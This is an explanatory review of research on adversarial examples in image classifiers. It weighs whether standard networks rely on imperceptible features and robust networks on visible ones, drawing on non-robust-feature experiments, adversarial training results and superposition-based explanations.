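# Do Standard Image Classifiers Rely on Features People Cannot See, and Robust Classifiers on Features They Can?

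## What the hypothesis says and the terms it uses

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label for it, such as "golden retriever" or "container ship". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from large collections of labelled photographs. They do well on new photographs, but someone who knows the network can alter a photograph too slightly for people to notice and cause the network to return a wrong label with high confidence. A photograph altered in this way is called an adversarial example. A robust classifier has been trained to withstand such changes, while a standard classifier has been trained only to label unaltered images correctly.

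The two kinds of classifier also seem to respond to different features. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, computed which pixels most affect a network's output. For robust networks, those pixels tended to follow edges and other things people recognise, while for standard networks they looked like noise. This finding led to the hypothesis that standard classifiers give too much weight to patterns people cannot see, while robust classifiers rely on the visible, salient features of a class.

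### Pixels, scores and gradients

A colour photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. At a common input size of 224 × 224 pixels, that makes 150,528 numbers. A neural network classifier passes these numbers through a series of layers (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*). A typical layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear rule, such as replacing every negative value with zero. The last layer produces one score for each class. ImageNet, a photograph collection used in many of this field's experiments, has 1,000 classes, so a classifier for it produces 1,000 scores. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the network's label is the class with the highest probability.

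The loss measures how wrong the network's answer is. The usual loss is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the average loss over the training images.

The same calculus also works on the image. With the weights held fixed, researchers can calculate how much a small change in each pixel would raise or lower a class score. The result is the input gradient. (Many papers use the gradient of the loss instead of a score.) It has one number for every number in the image, so researchers can display it as a picture. They call gradients perceptually aligned when following them adds things that people recognise as belonging to the class. *On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers* (Helland and VanHoudnos, 2021) studies the same effect under the name "human-recognizability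 phenomenon". An input gradient covers only small changes around one particular image, so it is a fairly local clue to what the network uses.

### Adversarial examples and budgets

The MIT lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) show a photograph of a pig to which an attacker has added faint noise. A person still sees the same pig, but a neural network labels the image an airliner.

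The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make. A common budget for ImageNet is 4/255 per pixel, which *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used to evaluate current robust classifiers. Under that budget, an attacker may raise or lower each of the 150,528 numbers in the pig photograph by at most 4 on its scale of 0 to 255. If a spot on the pig's flank has a red value of 180, the attacker can change that value to anything from 176 to 184.

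A cap on the change to any single value is a limit in the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 norm, the other common choice, caps the straight-line distance between the two images, so an attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it over many. A budget therefore means little unless the norm is stated. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

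*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such small changes matter using a simple model, a score that is a weighted sum of the inputs. The attacker raises each input by ε if its weight is positive and lowers it by ε if its weight is negative, so every change adds a little to the score. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score rises by ε × m × n. For a 224 × 224 colour image and a budget of 4/255 (on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1), that is about 2,360 times the size of an average weight. Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect, because the increases and decreases it causes in the score mostly cancel out.

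Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though more complicated than a weighted sum, behave enough like one for the same trick to work. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, computes the input gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one of their networks mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images. With ε set to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the changes are clearly visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

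So a budget is only a stand-in for what people can see, and apparently a poor one. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) found in a behavioural study that no pixel norm fits human perception, and neither do several alternatives, including a standard index of structural similarity. A non-robust feature is a pattern that predicts the class on unaltered images but can be reversed by a change within the budget. An imperceptible feature is one that helps to predict the class and that people do not notice. The two therefore need not be the same, though papers often treat them as if they were.

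### Making a classifier robust

Adversarial training is the usual method. It replaces the ordinary training goal with this one:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for a change to the image and L for the loss. The inner part finds the change within the budget ε that maximizes the loss. The outer part finds the weights that minimize the average of this worst-case loss over all images. When ε is zero, the formula describes ordinary training.

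Finding the exact worst change is out of reach for a large network, so engineers approximate it with a search called projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8 out of 255, seven steps and a step size of 2. One round goes like this:

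1. Take a training image and shift its values by random amounts within the budget.
2. Run the network on the result, compute the loss, and work back to the gradient of the loss for every pixel value.
3. Move each value by 2, in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. If any value now lies more than 8 from where it was in the original photograph, pull it back to 8. (This is the projection.)
5. Repeat the last three steps until there have been seven moves.
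6. Give the network the altered image with its *correct* label, and adjust the weights as in ordinary training.

The next time this image comes up, the search starts from a new random point and uses the network's updated weights.

Robustness is a matter of degree. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images, and 45.8% after a 20-step version of the attack had altered them. Reznik and colleagues used four newer ImageNet classifiers for their main experiment, all adversarially trained at 4/255. These scored between 71.0% and 79.7% on unaltered images, and between 42.2% and 62.3% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The ImageNet figures are not directly comparable with the CIFAR-10 ones, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes instead of ten and the budget was half as large.

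Randomized smoothing is the other common way to make a classifier robust. It runs any existing classifier on many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returns the most common label. Cohen and colleagues proved that this label cannot change if the image is altered by less than a certain ℓ2 distance. That distance grows with the strength of the noise and with the winning label's lead.

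### Four claims in one hypothesis

The hypothesis contains four claims, and each could be true or false separately:

- Standard classifiers use imperceptible features.
- They give those features too much weight.
- Robust classifiers use salient features, meaning patterns that people can see and could use to recognise the class.
- Those salient features are the ones people actually use.

A standard classifier could use both imperceptible and visible features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that the two are entangled, meaning that the non-robust features that attacks exploit rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust features. If that is right, a network's response to something invisible does not show that it ignores what is visible.

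The claims about robust classifiers do not follow from the training goal either. The formula above only penalises a network for changing its answer within the budget, and it includes nothing about human vision. Tsipras and colleagues expected robust networks to agree more closely with people because people are also unaffected by such small changes. This is reasonable, but a network and a person can ignore the same patterns and still rely on different ones.

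People may not base their answer on a feature even when they can plainly see it. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) describes a test using pictures that combine the shape of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. People call such a picture a cat, but convolutional networks, then the usual design for image classifiers, classify it as an elephant. People can see the elephant skin, and could probably name the animal from a close-up of it, but they go by shape when shape and texture conflict. A robust classifier that relied on texture would therefore satisfy the claim about salient features but not the claim about the features people use.

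A feature can also be visible without being part of the object. Open water is easy to see in a photograph of a container ship and helps to predict the label, but it is not part of the ship. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to make this distinction. They saw the images that most strongly activated a single neuron in a robust network, with the relevant region highlighted, and versions of those images that exaggerated whatever the neuron responded to. They then chose whether the region was on the main object, another object or the background.

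Backgrounds may matter more to robust classifiers than to standard ones. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) compared twenty adversarially trained models with standard ones on five datasets and found that the adversarially trained models relied more on backgrounds. That result may depend on the perturbation budget. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) also reports that adversarial training can make a network less reliable when accidental associations in the training data no longer hold, but it gives counterexamples at smaller budgets.

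### Too much for what?

The claim about weight is incomplete until one says what the weight is too much *for*.

A standard network might give imperceptible features more weight than is best for accuracy. If so, giving them less weight would improve its accuracy on new, unaltered photographs. Adversarial training, which discourages such features, usually lowers that accuracy instead. The CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% after adversarial training and 95.2% after standard training. Tsipras and colleagues also found that accuracy on unaltered images fell as training allowed larger perturbations, although adversarial training could help when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST. However, robust classification also requires a larger network, and Mądry and colleagues found that small networks gained robustness only by losing accuracy on ordinary images. This weakens the evidence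 that imperceptible features are useful, because some of the drop may come from limited network size and have little to do with those features.

Standard classifiers could rely too much on features people cannot see to be safe under attack, and this claim is hard to dispute. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues on handwritten digits, a standard network's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% when the fast gradient sign method could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network clearly depended on something an attacker could reverse. How much dependence is too much varies with the size of the changes allowed, and people can see changes of 0.3.

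"Too much" could also mean too much for the classifier to agree with people. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) calls adversarial vulnerability a "human-centric" phenomenon. Standard training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, and it gives a network no reason to prefer a tail or a pair of ears to any other equally predictive pattern. Using those other patterns is a mistake only by comparison with people, not by the measure the network was trained on. A network could be highly accurate, or resist every attack within the allowed budget, and still differ from people. This is the sense that matters when researchers generate images from a classifier and ask people to name the class.

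Researchers hold three main views of the difference between standard and robust classifiers. Ilyas and colleagues, like Tsipras and colleagues earlier, argue that photographs contain predictive patterns people cannot see, which standard training picks up and adversarial training discourages. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and attacks exploit the interference between them. Reznik and colleagues argue that resistance to small changes does not by itself make a classifier categorise images as people do, so even the best robust classifiers only partly match human vision.

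## The case that standard and robust classifiers use different features

The case that images contain predictive patterns people cannot see comes from two papers by an MIT group that included Dimitris Tsipras, Andrew Ilyas, Shibani Santurkar, Logan Engstrom and Aleksander Mądry. In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues gave a mathematical example in which the most accurate classifier has to rely on fragile features. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues reported experiments that found such features in ordinary photograph collections. Other researchers have since replicated the main experiment, but have also found that a supporting experiment is weaker evidence than it seemed and that some adversarial examples do not involve predictive features.

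### One strong feature and ten thousand weak ones

The 2018 example has two equally common classes, +1 and −1. Instead of pixels, each input has one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature matches the label y with probability p and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each weak feature is a random number from a bell curve with variance 1. The centre of the curve is η times the label, so it lies slightly above zero for one class and slightly below zero for the other:

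$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

Suppose that p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, and one that uses a single weak feature is right about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features still centres on 0.03 times the label, but its standard deviation is 0.01 instead of 1. The centre is now three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average gives the correct label about 99.9% of the time.

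An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06, which is 2η, can move each weak feature towards the wrong class. For inputs of class +1, the average of the weak features then centres on −0.03, where it was for class −1 before the attack, and accuracy drops to about 0.1%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign, and a classifier that uses it alone still scores 95%.

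A cleverer classifier would not solve the problem. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with an accuracy of at least 1 − δ on unaltered inputs has an accuracy under this attack of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

When p is 0.95, the limit is 19δ. A classifier with 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs can therefore have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. The classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches the limit exactly, with 95% accuracy both on unaltered inputs and under attack.

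The proof depends on what a classifier does when the strong feature and the weak features indicate different classes. On unaltered inputs, this happens mostly when the strong feature is wrong, which is 5% of the time. To score well above 95%, a classifier has to follow the weak features in those cases. The attack makes the weak features look just as they would for the other class, so they now conflict with the strong feature in the 95% of cases where the strong feature is right. The classifier can't distinguish these inputs from the unaltered ones where the strong feature is wrong, so it follows the weak features again and gets the class wrong. Each percentage point of ordinary accuracy that it gains by following the weak features lowers its accuracy under attack by 19 points.

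Relying on the weak features is the right choice if the goal is accuracy. The most accurate classifier possible follows Bayes' rule, adding up the evidence from all the features, measured in log odds. The strong feature contributes 2.9 in either direction, while the weak features together contribute 18 on average, so the strong feature affects the answer only when the weak ones are almost evenly balanced. This classifier is right about 99.95% of the time on unaltered inputs and about 0.6% of the time under attack. The claim that it gives the weak features too much weight must therefore rest on a standard other than accuracy, such as safety under attack or agreement with people.

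Adversarial training changes which features are useful. In a linear classifier, a feature helps under attack only if its average agreement with the label is larger than the attack's budget. In the example, that agreement is 0.9 for the strong feature and 0.03 for each weak one, and the budget is 0.06. Tsipras and colleagues studied a common type of linear classifier, with weak features slightly stronger than those above (η of at least 0.04 when d is 10,000). They proved that standard training produces a classifier that scores above 99% on unaltered inputs and below 1% under attack. They also proved that adversarial training gives the weak features no weight, and that the resulting classifier scores p with or without an attack.

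Linear classifiers trained to tell handwritten 5s from 7s showed a similar pattern in real data. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels that were only slightly correlated with the label, while the robust one, which was trained adversarially, ignored every pixel below a certain level of correlation. Standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels produced an even more robust classifier. Some of the faint correlations may have been accidents of a limited training set, so a real classifier may rely on some features that are both fragile and useless.

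In the example, a classifier must trade accuracy for robustness because the only robust feature is wrong 5% of the time. Photographs may not require that trade-off. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar problem in which a classifier could be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, yet standard training still produces a fragile one. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) analyses models in which the trade-off comes entirely from non-robust features and would disappear without them.

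Tsipras and colleagues measured the trade-off on photographs from CIFAR-10. Their standard network labelled 92.2% of unaltered images correctly. Adversarial training lowered this to 89.6% with a budget of 2/255, 86.5% with 4/255 and 79.6% with 8/255. Including unaltered images in the training recovered some of the lost accuracy, but usually reduced robustness by a similar amount. These results fit the example, although they do not show that invisible features caused the loss.

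### Useful, robust and non-robust features

To look for such features in photographs, Ilyas and colleagues first needed a definition. They count as a feature any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. They scale each feature so that it has an average of zero and a variance of one over all images. For two classes with labels y of +1 and −1, they define three terms:

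- A feature is **ρ-useful** if $\mathbb{E}[y\cdot f(x)]\ge\rho$ for some ρ above zero. On average, it points towards the correct label.
- A useful feature is **γ-robustly useful** if $\mathbb{E}\big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\big]\ge\gamma$ for some γ above zero. Here Δ is the set of changes an attacker may make. The feature still points towards the correct label on average after the most harmful of those changes.
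- A feature is **useful but non-robust** if it is ρ-useful for a ρ clearly above zero, but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ of zero or more.

In the example above, the attack lowers the strong feature's usefulness from 0.90 to 0.84. It lowers the usefulness of the weak features' average, scaled to a variance of one, from 0.95 to −0.95. The non-robust feature is therefore the more useful of the two on unaltered inputs.

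These definitions do not refer to people, and they include some features that seem irrelevant. Gabriel Goh noted that mixing a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one may produce a feature that counts as useful but non-robust. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, sees little reason for science to keep such mixtures, since a more useful feature could always replace them. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definitions allow these mixtures, but argue that they could not explain the results with mislabelled images, described below.

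### Rebuilding the training images

One of the 2019 experiments tried to remove non-robust features from a training set. If standard networks are fragile because of what is in the images, then standard training on the cleaned images should produce a more robust network. For CIFAR-10 the procedure was:

1. Train a robust network with adversarial training.
2. Take a training image, say of a frog, and record the activity it produces in the network's last layer before the class scores.
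3. Pick another training image at random, whatever its class, and change it in 1,000 small steps until it produces nearly the same activity as the frog.
4. Label the result "frog" and add it to the new training set.
5. Repeat this for every training image, then train a new network on the new set in the standard way.
6. Test the new network on the original test images.

The starting image is random, so whatever remains of it should be unrelated to the label. Only features that the robust network uses should help predict "frog". As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with a standard network in the first step. The table gives the share of test images that each network labelled correctly.

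| Training | Unaltered images | Attack, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Attack, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, on original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, on images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, on images rebuilt from the standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The network in the third row gained some robustness even though its training involved no attacks on it. New networks with other architectures gave the same results, so the rebuilt images did not simply encode the first network's weights.

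Later tests make this experiment look weaker. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used AutoAttack and measured 18.9% accuracy at the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, close to the original figure, but only about 12% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment. Standard training on the rebuilt images gave 42.2% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255 and 2.0% at 8/255, while an adversarially trained network scored 83.2% and 61.6% at the same budgets.

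To see what the new network had learned, Crawford and colleagues repeated the rebuilding procedure with it. As with a standard network, the resulting images mostly resembled their random starting images and had no visible connection with their labels. The non-robust features had returned. Crawford and colleagues explain this by entanglement, the idea from *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that robust features are partly made up of non-robust ones. If that is right, a training set that contains a visible feature also contains its non-robust components, and a network trained in the standard way can use those instead. The experiment still shows that the training images affect robustness, but it does not cleanly separate the two kinds of feature.

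### Learning from images with the wrong labels

The other 2019 experiment is much stronger evidence. It tests whether a network can learn to recognise ordinary photographs when the only reliable clues in its training set are changes that people can hardly see:

1. Train a standard network on the original images.
2. For each training image, choose a target class. In one version the target is random. In the other it is always the next class on the list, so every cat becomes a "deer".
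3. Alter the image, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, until the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Label the altered image with the target class. To a person, it is a picture of a cat with the wrong label.
5. Train a new network on these images and labels only.
6. Test the new network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

With random targets, most training images labelled "cat" did not look like cats. The new network still labelled 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad groups of animals, a network trained the same way scored 87.9%.

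With random targets, the alterations might add faint traces of visible features that a network could learn from. Goh measured this leakage and found that it could account for a small amount of accuracy. In the next-class version, however, the visible content consistently points to the wrong answer, so a network that learned what the images look like would label every real cat a deer. The new network still labelled 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly and gave the next-class answer for only 16.2%.

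Ilyas and colleagues also ran the next-class version with a robust network in the first step. The new network labelled 5.8% of the test images correctly and gave the next-class answer for 65.5%. It had learned from the visible content, presumably because small alterations that target a robust network contain few hidden clues.

Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with standard networks in 2026 and obtained accuracies of 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with next-class targets. These results confirm the main finding that small alterations that look meaningless to people can carry enough information about a class for a network to recognise new photographs of it. The next-class results also show that standard training picks up these patterns even when more visible ones are available. They do not show how much a standard classifier relies on such patterns after training on correctly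 labelled photographs, where both kinds of feature indicate the same class.

The finding also helps explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools others. If the networks learned similar non-robust features, altering those features should affect all the networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class images. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images.

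### Adversarial examples that carry no information

Some adversarial examples do not fit this account. In a reply to the 2019 paper, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but not other networks with the same training. A new network trained on them did not learn to classify normal images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist. They claim that predictive but fragile features are one source of vulnerability, and are enough to keep it a problem.

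Crawford and colleagues estimated how common each kind of adversarial example is. For each network they attacked, they trained four more in the same way from different random starting points. If an adversarial example also changed the answers of the other four, they counted it as altering a real pattern in the data. If it had little effect on the other four, they called it an adversarial bug. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, bugs made up about 64% of successful attacks when the attack size was limited to 1/255, but only 0.2% when the limit was 8/255.

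The bugs, adversarial examples that Crawford and colleagues had designed not to transfer, were also easy to undo. When the researchers applied the small crops, rotations and colour shifts used in training, about 86% of these examples went back to the correct label, while ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label about 95% of the time. New networks trained on the non-transferring examples learned essentially nothing, scoring 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with next-class targets.

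A successful attack alone is therefore not evidence of a predictive feature that people cannot see. Adversarial training also appears both to protect against bugs and to change which features a network uses. Still, the same measurements support a difference in features. On average, an attacker had to change pixel values by about 3/255 to alter the data features used by a standard network, and by about 13/255 to alter those used by an adversarially trained network.

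### Gradients that look like outlines

Tsipras and colleagues saw rough outlines in the input gradients of robust networks and noise in those of standard ones. This contrast appeared with handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and a set of ImageNet animals. They only rescaled the gradients and clipped extreme values, whereas earlier researchers had needed elaborate extra processing to get anything recognisable from the gradients of standard networks.

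They then followed the gradients much further than in training, allowing ℓ2 changes of up to 40 for the ImageNet animals, compared with 1 in training. When they used a robust network, the altered images took on visible traits of another class, which led to the use of robust classifiers for generating images. With a standard network, the result looked like the original photograph with noise on top.

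Ilyas and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model in which each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points. Suppose the clouds centre on (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), with a variance of 1 in the first direction and 0.01 in the second. The centres are ten times as far apart in the first direction, so a person would notice that difference. The best linear classifier divides each coordinate of the first centre by the variance in that direction, which gives weights of 1 and 10. Its gradient therefore points almost entirely in the second direction, 79 degrees away from the line between the centres.

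Adversarial training has the same effect as increasing both variances, and the effect is largest in the direction where the variance was small. When the strength parameter λ in the paper's formula is 10, the weights become about 0.84 and 0.73, and the angle falls to 35 degrees. The gradient then points more directly from one class to the other, so following it produces a change that people can see.

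This example also shows how a noisy gradient can mislead. In each direction, the centres lie one standard deviation from zero, so both directions are equally informative, and the standard classifier relies on them equally. The second direction dominates the gradient only because a gradient measures the effect of a fixed amount of change, which is large compared with the natural variation in that direction. A standard network could therefore rely heavily on visible features even if its gradient looks like noise. The noise might also have a different cause, such as interference between the features a network stores.

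### Other training goals

Li and colleagues challenge the 2019 paper most directly. They doubt that non-robust features are useful in any deep sense. A feature that people use, such as the shape of an ear, should help with many tasks. In the mislabelled-image experiment, the networks that supplied the features and the networks that learned from them were all trained to predict labels, so the experiment did not test whether the features help with other tasks.

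Li and colleagues rebuilt training sets from robust and standard networks as described above, then trained new networks on them with three methods that do not use labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to recognise two altered copies of an image as the same image. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in missing patches. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with the original images.

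On CIFAR-10, features from robust networks kept at least 79% of the original accuracy under every training goal, while features from standard networks kept as little as 31%. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, features from standard networks kept 65% with ordinary label training but only 14% with diffusion training. Similarly, adversarial examples often fooled networks with a different architecture and the same goal, but rarely fooled networks with a different goal. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a particular way of training.

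This result does not contradict the mislabelled-image experiment. A standard classifier trains on labels by definition, and Li and colleagues confirm that non-robust features work well for such networks. They reject the stronger claim that these features carry as much information about the content of an image as visible features do. Part of the difference may also come from the training goals. For example, a network that fills in patches or removes noise may gain little from patterns that make up only a tiny part of the image.

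Buckner argues that a predictive feature people cannot interpret may be an artifact, meaning something the processing method introduces, rather than a real property of the object or random noise. A lens flare, for example, helps predict where the sun is but is not part of the scene. He suggests, among other things, applying many different methods to the same data and putting more trust in features that keep appearing. Non-robust features do fairly well on this test when only the architecture changes, but badly when the training goal changes. The evidence so far suggests that they are real regularities in photographs, but that networks have a reason to learn them mainly when trained to predict labels.

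### Medical images

If non-robust features are common regularities, they should also appear in images other than everyday photographs. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, ran the experiment with random wrong labels on five collections of small medical images. On all five, the new network did much better than guessing. It reached 59.2% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. (These figures average the accuracy over classes, so common classes do not dominate.) An adversarially trained network scored 83.7% on the same X-rays, only slightly more than the network trained on wrong labels.

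Mouton and colleagues also found that discouraging these features through adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2 to 12 percentage points. On tissue slides, for example, it fell from 88.6% to 76.1%. But when they blurred the images, compressed them, added noise or changed the contrast, the adversarially trained networks did better than standard ones on four of the five collections. On retinal scans altered in these ways, they scored 60.9%, against 27.7% for standard networks.

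Features that help a classifier in one hospital can therefore cause errors in another with different scanners or poorer images. But the image damage in these tests was artificial, and training the standard networks to handle it, which Mouton and colleagues did not do, might have narrowed the gap. They also assume, without having tested radiologists, that specialists cannot see the patterns.

### Errors on unaltered photographs

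Non-robust features might also cause mistakes on unaltered photographs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared a standard and a robust network on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. The standard network was more accurate overall (76.2% against 70.4%), but it misclassified 2,140 images (4.3%) that the robust network got right. The reverse happened on 5,002 images (10.0%).

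Zhang and colleagues suspected that fine detail was misleading the standard network on the 2,140 images, so they filtered it out. The network then labelled 31.8% of these images correctly. The same filter lowered the standard network's accuracy to 85.1% on the images that both networks had originally labelled correctly. On the 5,002 images that only the standard network had labelled correctly, a stronger filter cut its accuracy from 100% to 23.7%. Fine detail seems to help the standard network more often than it hurts, as one would expect if training gives it roughly the weight that is best for accuracy.

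When Zhang and colleagues transferred the misleading fine detail from one of the 2,140 images to another photograph, the standard network repeated its earlier mistake only 0.17% of the time. They conclude that fine detail misleads the network only when it lines up with the larger shapes in the same image.

At least some of these results have a simpler explanation. Any two networks disagree on some images, often because the images are borderline cases for one of them. If researchers select images that one network got wrong and another got right, almost any small change to the images will correct some of the errors. Trimming 2% from the edges of the images removed 738 of the 2,140 images from the group, slightly more than the filter had corrected, and added 873 others. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often two standard networks disagree in this way, so it is unclear how many of the 2,140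 errors come from non-robust features.

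## The case that the noise comes from how networks store and compute features

A standard classifier could recognise dogs by their ears, muzzles and fur, as a robust one might, and still have an input gradient that looks like noise. The gradient reflects everything the network computes, including its response to combinations of pixel values that no photograph contains. Some researchers therefore look inside the network for the cause of the noise and of adversarial examples. One proposed explanation is interference between features that share the same units, and another is sensitivity to changes that never occur in natural images.

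### More features than dimensions

A layer with 512 units describes each image with 512 numbers. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often assume that each feature a network has learned, such as "pointed ear", corresponds to a direction in this 512-dimensional space. The feature's activation is how strongly it is present in a given image. ("Feature" here means something the network represents. Ilyas and colleagues used the word for any function of the image.)

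If the directions that represent features all had to be at right angles to one another, a layer of 512 numbers could store only 512 features. A network can store more by letting the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that ResNet-18, a common and fairly small image classifier, computes 1,000 ImageNet scores from 512 numbers, which makes at least some overlap unavoidable.

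Overlap has a cost. Write $f_i$ for the direction of feature i, with length 1, and $a_i$ for its activation. The layer's activity h is the sum of all the directions, each multiplied by its activation. To read off feature j, the network takes the inner product of h with $f_j$, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results:

$$f_j\cdot h \;=\; a_j+\sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(f_i\cdot f_j)$$

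The first term is the true activation of feature j, and the rest is interference. Each of the other features adds a spurious activation equal to its own activation times the inner product of its direction with that of feature j. The inner product is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones.

Interference does little harm on ordinary photographs. Most features are absent from any one image, so few features interfere at once, and the network can learn a threshold that blocks small spurious activations. An attacker can get past the threshold by activating many features at once. If 100 features each have an inner product of 0.1 with "dog", raising each by 0.05 raises the dog feature by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5. Gorton and Lewis add that the damage builds up through the network, because false activations in one layer become inputs to the next, where the attacker can exploit interference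 again.

Stevinson and colleagues give an example with three classes in two dimensions. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and ship, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71). Ship has an inner product of 0.71 with cat and −0.71 with dog. If an input contains 0.5 of dog, 0.4 of cat and no ship, the scores are 0.5 for dog and 0.4 for cat, and the network correctly answers "dog". Adding 0.1 of ship raises the cat score to 0.47 and lowers the dog score to 0.43, while the ship score is only 0.03. The network now answers "cat", although the attacker added only ship and the input still contains more dog than cat.

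The most efficient attack subtracts the original class's direction from the target's, then changes each input in proportion to the inner product of that input's direction with the difference. In this example, the attack adds 1.41 units of ship for every unit of cat it adds and unit of dog it removes. If the ship direction were (0.71, 0.71) instead, adding ship would raise the cat and dog scores equally, so the attack would not change the ship input.

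An attack on a real photograph might combine traces of many unrelated features, chosen only because their directions overlap with the target's. Gorton and Lewis suggest that this is why adversarial changes look like noise. If they are right, the features could all be ordinary ones that people can see.

### Tests in small networks

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in toy networks that Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. These networks compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and are trained to reconstruct the original 100, not to classify anything. The rarer each feature is in the training data, the more features the network packs into its 20 units, so the researchers could control superposition by changing how rare the features were.

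They trained 30 such networks and attacked each with changes of up to 10% of the average input size. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability where networks stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, average interference was about twice as high in the standard network as in the robust one. However, robust networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

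The toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues do classify. Each input contains separate pieces of evidence for every class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence in total. After an attack, the researchers could therefore check whether the correct answer had really changed. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network stored the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct one. With more classes per dimension, accuracy under attack fell steeply:

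| Size of the hidden layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

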